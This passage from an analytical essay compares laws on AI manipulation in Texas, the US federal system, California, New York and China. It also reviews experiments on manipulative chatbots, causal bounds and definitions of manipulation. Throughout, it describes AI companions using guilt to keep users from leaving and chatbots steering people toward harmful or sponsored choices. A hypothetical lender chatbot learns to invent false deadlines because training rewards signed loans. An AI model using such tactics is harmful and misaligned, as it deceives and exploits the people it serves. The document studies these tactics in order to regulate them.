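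In March 2025, Capriglione introduced a shorter bill with the same title. It kept the heading about circumventing informed decisions, but the text under it now only forbade AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, as defined by existing Texas consumer law. A new section covered AI intentionally developed or deployed to incite people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

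Only the section on incitement became law. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which the governor signed in June 2025, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" any of those three things. The section is still headed "Manipulation of human behavior" and has applied since 1 January 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025).

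It is a stretch to call what the Texas law prohibits manipulation, because the system need not bypass anyone's judgement. A chatbot that openly and sincerely argues for violence would be outside Article 5(1)(a), but its developer would break the Texas law if they intended it to do that. The section isn't quite a harm test either, because it doesn't require that anyone suffer harm or even be likely to. Some crimes hurt nobody, such as a nineteen-year-old using a fake ID to buy a beer.

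The intent requirement excludes most of the cases that worry critics of the EU's ban. Marek's lender wanted a signed loan, which is neither violence nor a crime. The company behind Eliza, the chatbot in the Belgian suicide case, apparently wanted only to keep its users talking. A company whose chatbot learns harmful tactics through reinforcement learning could also say it never intended them. The state might argue that a company that knew about the harm and did nothing must have accepted it, but that would not show that the company aimed to cause it.

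Free speech protections may help explain why Texas chose such a narrow rule. American constitutional law protects most persuasion, including much bad advice, but incitement is an established exception. The act also provides that nobody may read it as imposing a requirement that adversely affects free speech.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company sixty days to fix the violation. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot fix is between $80,000 and $200,000.

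Dropping the clause on deceptive trade practices probably changed less than dropping the EU's test, because Texas consumer law applies to a seller's lies whether a person or a chatbot tells them. The act keeps one minor remnant of a will test, which bars government agencies from using a dark pattern when they tell people that they are talking to an AI.

### The FTC protects free choice by asking about injury

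American federal law deals with commercial manipulation mainly through a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces. Under the unfairness part of the ban, the FTC must show three things about a practice:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.
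- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

This is a harm test, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994. But in an earlier policy statement, the FTC (1980) explained it partly in terms of free choice. The agency normally relies on consumers to compare products and avoid bad ones. It does not aim to second-guess what people buy, but it acts when a seller creates or exploits "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking".

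The FTC gave several examples of such obstacles. Sellers may withhold information about price or performance. They may use undue influence on especially susceptible people, such as by promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. In one case, a company's workmen took apart customers' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services.

A customer whose furnace has been taken apart knows what is happening and chooses to sign, much as Atiyah said of people under duress. The FTC can accept this because it has to show only that she could not reasonably have avoided the injury. It does not need a theory of the will to show that a cold house in winter left her little choice.

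Under this test, impaired choice matters only when it leads to injury, so Tom has no complaint. Someone whose AI companion has caused distress without measurable damage usually has none either, because emotional harm is ordinarily not enough under the FTC's statement. Emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury.

The FTC's test is better suited to the shopping assistant whose hidden cues cost five million customers €2 each. The European Commission wants the effect on each individual to be significant, but the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Customers also cannot avoid cues they don't notice. The company's profit would count in its favour only if some of the money benefited consumers or competition, for instance by paying for lower prices elsewhere in the shop. The FTC would therefore have a good case against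 an American company that did this.

In 1964 the FTC had also listed unethical or unscrupulous conduct as a factor. By 1980 it had concluded that this factor was "largely duplicative", since truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy, and it promised not to rely on the factor separately. The welfarist's reply about manipulation is similar. The FTC's generalisation may well be right about business, but the argument over Tom concerns the exceptions.

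The FTC had a practical reason to focus on injury. In the 1970s it used its unfairness power against perceived violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress, according to a later speech on the FTC website. In its 1980 statement, the agency also acknowledged that "undue influence" in advertising is hard to define, and limited action on it to practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury. Requiring harm makes the test less dependent on a vague idea of free choice.

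Deception is a separate violation that doesn't require proof of substantial injury. If an American lender falsely told a customer that an offer ended at midnight, the FTC would need to show only that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their decision, even if the customer lost only $15. But the FTC protects people in commerce, so neither test would help a voter like Nadia much.

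### California and New York treat interfaces and companions separately

California's privacy law comes much closer to a pure test of whether a person's will was overcome. An amendment that voters approved in 2020 defines a dark pattern as a user interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The definition does not mention harm. Under the state's regulations, a company's intent is relevant but not decisive.

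California's wording closely resembles recital 29 of the EU's AI Act, which refers to autonomy, decision-making and free choice, but in California the words appear in an operative provision. If a company uses a dark pattern to get someone to agree to a use of their data, the agreement does not count as consent.

A definition this broad works partly because a court only has to decide whether an app's design impaired a particular choice about personal data, not whether the app subverted somebody's autonomy in general. The answer is fairly easy if the button for accepting tracking is large and green and the option to refuse is four menus deep. It would be harder if Ana's companion asked, in its usual affectionate tone, whether it could share their conversations with advertisers. The companion's message may be part of the interface, but the state would have to show that its tone substantially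 impaired her choice.

The two states' laws on AI companions use neither test to define manipulation. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("The main lines of regulation and compliance boundaries for human-like AI interaction"), note that California's 2025 law, SB 243, requires operators to recognise suicidal thoughts and intervene. It also requires them to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must also take steps to keep the companion from showing these users sexually explicit images.

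New York's law, passed as part of a state budget, took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

These duties are easier to check than a ban on manipulation. An inspector can type a message about suicide and see how the companion responds, or keep a conversation going for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. But the reminder only addresses the risk that users forget the companion is software. A user who knows it is software may still let it talk her out of seeing her friends. Experiments are needed to show whether companions actually have such effects.

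Operators must follow California's law whether or not anyone is harmed, but a user can sue only if a violation caused them an actual injury. A missing notice by itself would not be enough. An injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

People can also sue over a chatbot's conduct under product liability law. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case in which a federal court declined, at an early stage, to assume that the First Amendment protected a companion chatbot's output. The court allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over defects in the app's design. A claimant would have to prove harm and a defect, but not that the chatbot had overcome anybody's will.

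### China added harm to its rule on emotional manipulation

China has gone further in regulating what AI companions say and do. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and interacts with people emotionally. The final rules followed in April 2026, and the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa published a full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

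| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | Forbidden if it damages users' dignity and mental health | Forbidden if it induces unreasonable decisions and harms users' lawful rights and interests |
| Other ways of inducing unreasonable decisions | Algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps", with no harm condition | Covered only as "other means", with the same harm condition |
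| Damage to relationships | Services may not damage users' social relationships | Services may not cater excessively to users, induce dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Forbidden | No equivalent ban |

The draft listed emotional manipulation with verbal abuse as a way of hurting people, and a separate clause protected people's decisions whether or not any harm followed. The final version moves emotional manipulation into the clause on decisions, which now also requires harm.

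It is less certain whether the Chinese rules require harm as well as an unreasonable decision, because sources connect the two differently. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the clause as covering unreasonable decisions "that harm" users' lawful rights and interests, and City-Yuwa also treats the harm as part of the same violation. An English news report from the World Internet Conference (2026) instead joins irrational decisions and infringed rights with "or", which would make either sufficient. The Chinese paraphrase by 段 and colleagues puts the two phrases side by side without a word for "and" or "or". Latham & Watkins and City-Yuwa are probably the better guides, since lawyers have more reason than journalists to be careful about this wording.

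Even if both conditions apply, the harm need not be significant. An AI companion that used emotional manipulation to sell someone a pointless €15 gift would probably harm a lawful interest, because people have a lawful interest in their money. It is harder to say whether deciding for oneself is also a lawful interest, but if it is, the harm condition excludes very little.

More strangely, the Chinese clause also depends on whether the decision itself was reasonable. A will test normally concerns how someone reached a decision, and allows people to decide foolishly if they decide for themselves. Considering the decision itself might make manipulation easier to recognise when a lonely man spends his savings on virtual gifts. But the clause would not protect Tom, because his decision to stop smoking was reasonable. An official could also call a user's risky career change or unpopular opinion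 unreasonable, and that danger is greater because the same article bans content that conflicts with "socialist core values".

Other provisions don't depend on any particular decision by the user. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to control users' psychology, replace their social contacts or induce dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. An inspector could test this in a minute. The rule concerns leaving a conversation, so it wouldn't necessarily cover Ana's attempt to cancel her subscription, but it would cover a companion that begged her to stay every time she said goodnight.

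The clause on dependence most closely describes the companion that rewarded its user for staying at home. The companion's providers would probably say that they were only being friendly and that the user had drifted away from her friends for other reasons. The regulator would have to prove dependence or addiction and a damaged relationship, but would not need to identify an evening when she would otherwise have gone out.

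The rules apply only to services that provide continuing emotional interaction. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it covered just AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, question-answering and work assistants that do not involve such interaction. It would therefore not cover Marek's lender, and most likely not Nadia's chatbot either.

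The rules bar minors from using virtual partners or virtual relatives and entitle older people to extra guidance. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services and how to achieve it"), criticise the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They would also consider a person's mental condition, which would matter for a lonely or depressed 40-year-old.

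Harm also affects the penalty. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious violations or a refusal to correct them run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences, the fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000). A large company could easily afford this, so the power to order it to stop providing the service is probably the stronger deterrent.

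The table compares the main provisions, using the likeliest reading where the wording is disputed.

| Provision | Will test | Harm test | Intent required | Who is protected | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, Article 17 | Yes, and probably enough by itself | Only for forced decisions | No | Any individual | The state's AI authority, with penalties under other laws |
| Texas, first bill (abandoned) | Yes | Yes, significant harm | No, effect was enough | Any person or group | Attorney general |
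| Texas, enacted law | No | No, but it covers only encouragement of self-harm, harm to others or crime | Yes | People the AI might incite, and their possible victims | Attorney general |
| US federal unfairness test | Only as a reason why people could not avoid injury | Yes, substantial injury | No | Consumers | FTC |
| California, dark patterns | Yes | No | No | Consumers making choices about their data | Privacy agency and attorney general |
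| California, AI companions | No | Only when a user sues | No | Users, with extra duties towards minors | Injured users, through the courts |
| New York, AI companions | No | No, though some duties aim to prevent self-harm | No | Users | Attorney general |
| China, clause on emotional manipulation | Partly, since the decision must also be unreasonable | Yes, harm to lawful rights and interests | No | Users of services with continuing emotional interaction | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |

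## Can experiments show that an AI impaired a choice or caused harm?

A Chinese inspector can check in a minute whether an AI companion lets its users leave a conversation, but showing that the companion's messages changed anyone's decision or left anyone worse off takes much more work. Researchers study this with randomised experiments, which assign people by chance to either a manipulative chatbot or a comparison group. If the groups are large and then behave differently, the chatbot is probably the reason.

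The experiments so far give good evidence that AI can change people's choices. They give weaker evidence that it impairs people's ability to decide, and almost none that it causes significant harm.

### Looking for the technique

Manipulative techniques are the easiest thing to measure because researchers don't need human participants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, OpenAI's GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies, which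 shows that the behavior isn't inevitable in companion apps.

The audit is good evidence of what the apps do, but someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation. About a third of the replies in question made users feel they were leaving too soon, as polite hosts also do with their guests.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a similar difficulty when they tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They used another AI to look for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency and appeals to guilt, in conversations about public policy. When the researchers told Gemini to use such cues, they appeared in 30.3% of its responses. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, the cues appeared in 8.8%. The second figure is more relevant to a company like Marek's lender, which may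 have told its chatbot only to sell loans. But the AI that looked for the cues, though right about 95% of the time on clear examples, agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline ones.

### Changing what people choose

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 233 adults each considered three imaginary decisions. Some were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one option that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns.

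Some of the agents tried to help, while others secretly steered people towards a harmful option. In financial decisions, people's preferences shifted for the worse in 61.4% of cases with a manipulative agent and 28.3% with a helpful one. In emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Giving the manipulative agent a list of psychological tactics made no clear difference to these rates.

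These gaps are large but hard to apply to a legal test. Sabour and colleagues counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a shift for the worse. Their comparison agent gave good advice, and in 31.7% of the financial cases it moved people towards the best option. The experiment therefore compares manipulation with help, while a court might want to compare it with leaving the person alone. Article 5(1)(a) requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken, and whether the experiment shows such a decision depends on what "otherwise" means.

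Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made the comparison more carefully in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book that they would actually receive. Most of the readers didn't know that the researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that listed those books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. The two chatbots had the same interface and put the same books first, so the 34-point difference almost certainly came from what the persuasive one wrote. The result was similar for five models from different companies.

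De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the companions' farewell tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then sent a goodbye message. If the companion simply wished them well, they stayed another 16 seconds on average. If it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed 98 seconds. Four other tactics, including begging and pretending to grab the user's arm, kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. The researchers describe the effect as up to fourteen times more engagement, but the largest average increase in time was 82 seconds.

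The participants had not decided to leave, either. The researchers told them to say goodbye, so someone who replied "what is it?" wasn't necessarily giving up a plan to do something else. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants said again that they were leaving, which is better evidence of a conflict. People also stayed out of curiosity or anger, and there was no sign that they stayed for enjoyment.

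An AI that uses manipulative techniques more often does not always change more people's choices. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some people talked with Gemini, while a comparison group read cards that argued for one side. Gemini changed people's investment preferences much more often than the cards did, but on health it did little better, and in one comparison it did worse. When told to use manipulative cues, Gemini used them far more often, but the number of people it persuaded usually did not change significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less change. A regulator therefore can't assume that manipulative messages in a log changed people's choices, however many there are.

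A regulator also cannot rely on users who say that a chatbot convinced them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told people that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Nobody had told the AI to push people either way. Participants rated the AI's advice as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advice. Yet the average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated advisers as less manipulative when the advisers agreed with them more, so a survey that asks users whether a chatbot manipulated them may understate manipulation by chatbots that flatter them.

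### Did anyone become less able to decide?

Good advice also changes people's choices, so a changed choice is not evidence of impairment. Much political persuasion, for example, seems to work by giving people information.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which the AI tried to change their view, and a control group had no such conversation. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. In one of the experiments, more than a third of the immediate effect remained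 a month later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, AI lost its advantage over expert human persuaders when the researchers limited how much information it could deliver. People who made more checkable claims were also more persuasive.

This looks like ordinary persuasion, except that some of the claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. A voter could therefore come away with more arguments and more false beliefs. It is less clear whether the false claims were what persuaded people. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only about 2.5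 percentage points.

Checking claims one by one would also miss what Nadia's chatbot did before the referendum. Everything it told her about childhood cancer might be true, but it left out the reassuring studies. To find out whether a conversation impaired someone's judgement, researchers have to test what the person understood afterwards.

One way to test whether an AI impaired a choice or caused harm is to ask people questions that have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correct answers in a quiz. Some took it alone, and others chatted with a person or with the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the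 time when it was wrong. Honest persuasion succeeded more often partly because many people would have got those answers right anyway, so a high success rate is weak evidence of manipulation.

In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, people did worse on a quiz and earned less when Claude argued for wrong answers than people who took the quiz alone. This is probably the closest an experiment has come to measuring both impaired understanding and a real loss. But the researchers banned participants from looking anything up, which people at home can do, and Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on.

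Experiments can also test whether people noticed the influence. In the bookshop experiment, only 22% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 15% did when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions. That fits the view of manipulation as hidden influence. However, when Salvi and colleagues warned people and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one. These people may have paid little attention to the label and so remained poorly informed. Or they may have understood it and liked the book anyway, in which case a lack of information doesn't explain why their choice changed.

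The most promising method is to tell people everything and let them decide again. After Salvi and colleagues explained which books they had sponsored, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by about five percentage points. The experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) goes further. Participants first say what they think the AI was trying to achieve, then learn about its hidden incentive and say whether they still plan to follow its advice.

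If someone keeps to a decision after learning the truth, the missing information probably didn't matter much. This test isn't conclusive, because people like to defend choices they have already made, and some may change their minds out of irritation. It would also fail for the woman whose AI companion taught her to prefer being alone, because she could learn exactly what it had done and still want to stay home.

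| Study | Participants and AI | Comparison | Technique | Changed choice | Impaired understanding | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | 233; GPT-4o | Helpful AI | Chosen by the researchers | Yes, in imaginary cases | Not tested directly | None possible |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1,161 in the experiment described; GPT-4 | A polite goodbye | Found in real apps | Yes, people stayed longer | Not tested directly | Not tested |
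| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101; Gemini 3 Pro | One-sided cards | Counted by an AI judge | Yes, mostly about investment | Not tested directly | No real harm |
| Salvi and colleagues | 2,012; five models | Search page or neutral chatbot | Chosen by the researchers | Yes, a real book | Partly, by asking who noticed | None found |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,242, including human persuaders; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Quiz alone or human persuader | Arguing for wrong answers | Yes | Yes, through wrong answers | Small loss of earnings |
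| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977; 19 models | No persuasive conversation | Strategies and accuracy of claims | Opinions only | Not tested directly | Not tested |
| Maier and colleagues | 572; ChatGPT-5.5 | Human advice or none | Flattery | None found | Not tested | Not tested |

### Who would have chosen differently?

Even a perfect experiment cannot show what a particular person would have done without the influence. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 hesitant borrowers into two groups of 100. A chatbot tells one group that the offer ends at midnight, which is false, and doesn't mention a deadline to the other. Sixty people in the deadline group take an expensive loan, and forty in the other group do. (With groups this small, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but suppose it is exact.)

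It is tempting to say that the deadline changed 20 decisions. But it may have pushed some people into borrowing and put others off, and the experiment shows only the net result. Two very different populations would produce the same totals:

| What a borrower would do | If the deadline puts nobody off | If the deadline reverses every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow with or without the deadline | 40 | 0 |
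| Borrow only with the deadline | 20 | 60 |
| Borrow only without it | 0 | 40 |
| Never borrow | 40 | 0 |

Either way, 60 people borrow with the false deadline and 40 borrow without it. So the deadline caused at least 20 of the 60 to borrow, and possibly all 60.

Tian and Pearl derived general limits of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). In a simple randomised experiment, the lower limit is the difference between the two acceptance rates divided by the rate in the exposed group, which here is 20 divided by 60, or one third. The upper limit is the share of people who would refuse without the influence divided by the share who accept with it, capped at 100%. Here both shares are 60%, so the upper limit is 100%.

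If Marek is one of the 60 and a court knows nothing else about him, the chance that the deadline made the difference is between one third and certainty, so the experiment cannot tell the court whether this is more likely than not. If the court assumes that false deadlines never put anyone off borrowing, the chance is exactly one third, and Marek needs other evidence, such as a log that shows he had stopped typing before the deadline appeared. The experiment alone would show that the chance is above one half only if the deadline more than doubled the rate of borrowing.

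Some real results pass that mark. In the bookshop experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot and 26.8% with the neutral one, so at least 56% of those who chose one with the persuasive chatbot would not have done so with the neutral one. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini had instructions to manipulate 502 people whose initial investment preference it opposed, and 327 of them switched to the fund it favoured. With the cards, 153 of 435 switched. Therefore at least 150 of the 327, or 46%, and possibly nearly all of them, would not have switched with the cards.

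Small differences in the reported figures can change the result. In the main text, Sabour and colleagues report harmful shifts in 61.4% of financial cases with the manipulative agent and 28.3% with the helpful one, for a minimum of 54%. Their abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, for a minimum of 43%. Both sets of figures show a large effect, but only those in the main text would be enough for an individual claim.

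More information about the participants can narrow the range, but *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) explains that it must come from before the influence began. Suppose half the borrowers in each group had rent due that week. Among them, 45 of 50 borrow with the deadline and 15 of 50 without it. Among the rest, 15 of 50 borrow with the deadline and 25 of 50 without it, perhaps because they dislike pressure. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the same calculation within each half shows that the deadline led between 30 and 50 people to borrow. If Marek had rent due, the chance that he borrowed because of the deadline is between 67% and 78%, which makes his case much stronger.

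The 20-point rise is more useful to a regulator using the average-person standard, who doesn't have to prove anything about Marek. But the lender could still argue that the deadline leaves the typical applicant unaffected, because if it deters nobody, 80 of every 100 borrowers would make the same decision with or without it.

The average person in consumer law is not a statistical average, so this argument shouldn't succeed automatically. But it has merit if the 20 people were all unusually gullible. Researchers could check this by measuring beforehand how carefully people read loan terms, then testing whether the deadline also works on careful readers. They would still have to show that the deadline impaired these people's judgement, because an honest reminder that interest rates were about to rise might produce the same 20 extra loans.

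### What safe experiments cannot show about harm

Akbulut and colleagues cite the "significant harm" in the EU's AI Act but explain that they used a lower standard, mainly because researchers cannot ethically seriously harm people to test whether a chatbot can do so. They treat changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. The proxy is rough because the two funds were fictional, and Gemini had instructions to recommend the safer one to some participants and the riskier one to others. A participant who took its advice might have ended up with a more sensible investment.

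The bookshop experiment had real consequences, but there is little sign that it left anyone worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were on average no worse than the others. People the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Most people in every group took the dollar, which suggests that little was at stake.

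Experiments with small stakes can make manipulation look either stronger or weaker than it is. People may follow a chatbot's advice about an imaginary fitness tracker because nothing depends on it, but think hard before borrowing €3,000. On the other hand, someone frightened about the rent may be easier to manipulate than a volunteer earning a few pounds for an online study. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses to protect them. That was the right decision, but it means we can learn little from their results about some of the people whom manipulative AI is most likely to harm.

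Short experiments are also poorly suited to measuring influence that builds slowly. The conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on AI with hidden incentives, last five to ten turns and concern a fictional situation. An AI companion can talk to the same person every evening for two years. Multiplying the effect of one conversation by 700 would only be a guess, because people may get used to a tactic or become more dependent on the companion.

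*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a longer experiment that found little harm or benefit on average. People used AI for a month, and the researchers randomly varied how much it behaved as if it wanted a relationship. The relationship-seeking versions made people feel slightly better during conversations but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was precise enough to suggest that any average change was very small, probably no more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

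But an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an AI companion caused a severe decline in emotional health, of two standard deviations, in one user in 200. On a service with a million users, that would be 5,000 people. The average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, and an experiment of this kind would miss it.

Surveys can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This resembles what happened to the woman who lost touch with her friends. However, the researchers did not decide who kept using the service, so people who were already losing friends may have turned to it for company. The 63% who did not answer the second survey may also have been doing better or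 worse than those who did. Finally, surveys usually rely on people's own reports of their well-being, and someone who has grown used to being alone may not report a loss.

Researchers can ethically run a long experiment on harm by removing the influence. A companion service could randomly choose some of its heavy users and stop using guilt when they say goodbye. If those users were seeing their friends more than the other heavy users were six months later, that would be good evidence that the guilt had been harming the others. The experiment would not show which users had been harmed, and the service would have to agree to run it.

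For a case like Marek's, a regulator could combine two kinds of evidence. An experiment might show that a false deadline leads to 20 extra loans for every 100 hesitant applicants. The lender's records might show that 5% of its borrowers are evicted within a year. With 10,000 hesitant applicants, that would mean 2,000 extra loans and perhaps 100 evictions. The regulator would still have to show that the loans caused the evictions, since some of these people might have lost their homes anyway. People who borrow only because of a deadline may also be evicted at a different rate from other borrowers. They might be more cautious with money, and so more likely to repay, or they might have hesitated because they suspected they couldn't repay.

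## Which definition of manipulation could a regulator enforce?

Even if a regulator could show how many evictions a lender's false deadlines had caused, it would still need a definition of manipulation that covers false deadlines and leaves honest sales talk alone. Researchers have proposed several, mostly while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. A definition can be philosophically sound and still be of little use to an investigator, so it makes sense to judge them by four practical criteria:

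- Investigators can obtain the evidence.
- Ordinary persuasion stays lawful.
- A company cannot escape the rule by making a trivial change to its product.
- Companies can tell in advance what the rule forbids.

It is hard for one definition to meet all four requirements. A ban on fake countdown clocks is easy to obey, and violations are easy to prove, but a company can replace the clock with a sentence that creates the same false urgency. A ban on exploiting people's weaknesses is harder to evade, but companies would have to guess what it covers.

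### Incentives and intentions in software

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focus on systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. The chatbot used by Marek's lender may have been such a system, if it learned to invent deadlines because training rewarded it for signed loans.

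On their account, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it earns more reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which maps what the system does, what its actions change and what earns it reward. In the lender's case, arrows run from the chatbot's message to Marek's belief about the deadline, from his belief to his signature, and from his signature to the reward. Because the path to the reward passes through Marek's belief, the chatbot has an incentive to influence that belief.

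An investigator could draw this diagram from the lender's training records, but the diagram for an honest chatbot looks the same. If the chatbot explains the interest rate clearly and the customer signs, the path to the reward also passes through the customer's beliefs. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that software that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what pupils believe. A language model may also manipulate people without an incentive to do so, by copying manipulative talk from the novels and web pages in its training data.

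Incentives are more useful for prevention. If the lender rewarded its chatbot for loans that customers repaid, the chatbot would get less reward for using false deadlines than it does now. It would still get some, because some customers who signed under pressure would repay.

Intent is supposed to separate systems that have an incentive from those that reliably act on it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they take no position on whether the system has a mind, and that this definition does not excuse the designers.

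Henry Ashton, one of the paper's authors, has proposed a definition of intent with four conditions. Under it, the lender's chatbot would intend Marek's signature if it could have sent a different message, could detect that he had signed, foresaw that the deadline would make him sign, and benefited from the signature. The lender's records could establish all of these except foresight. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what the model predicts about customers, and a language model does not store its predictions in a form anyone can look up.

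Another test doesn't require looking inside the model. Kenton and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, define an agent roughly as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. An investigator could therefore retrain a copy of the chatbot on simulated customers who walk away whenever they hear a deadline. If the copy stopped mentioning deadlines, that would be good evidence that the original used them because they worked. But the investigator would need the lender's model and training software, and the lender would dispute whether the simulated customers were realistic.

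Requiring intent may not be worth the trouble. Carroll and colleagues want to keep some notion of intent because a definition without it could cover a system that tried a harmful trick once, at random, while it was learning. But a regulator can use the lender's logs to separate accidents from techniques much more easily than it can prove intent. Law in related fields can also work without intent. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the UK.

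### What the user fails to notice

Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues wrote *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023) when the draft ban still covered only subliminal techniques. They reject the narrow definition, under which a technique is subliminal if people are unaware of the stimulus itself. This definition leaves out most of the worrying cases. It is also hard to apply, because one person may see a flash that another misses, and someone who usually sees it may miss it when tired.

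Their broad definition counts a technique as subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. One of their examples is Uber, which told drivers who were about to stop work that they were just a few dollars short of a round sum. The drivers could read the message but might not have known that Uber had chosen an arbitrary target because people dislike missing targets. The Commission's Guidelines now describe subliminal techniques in very similar terms, so this definition could matter in practice.

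Bermúdez and colleagues turn it into a procedure that a company can follow:

1. Check whether the system influences people's decisions in predictable ways.
2. If it does, check for each of the three kinds of unawareness.
3. If any is present, ask whether the technique significantly reduces people's ability to form their own values or act on them.
4. If it does, assess the risk of harm to users and to anyone else their behaviour may affect.
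5. Keep monitoring the system, and keep the records as evidence of due diligence.

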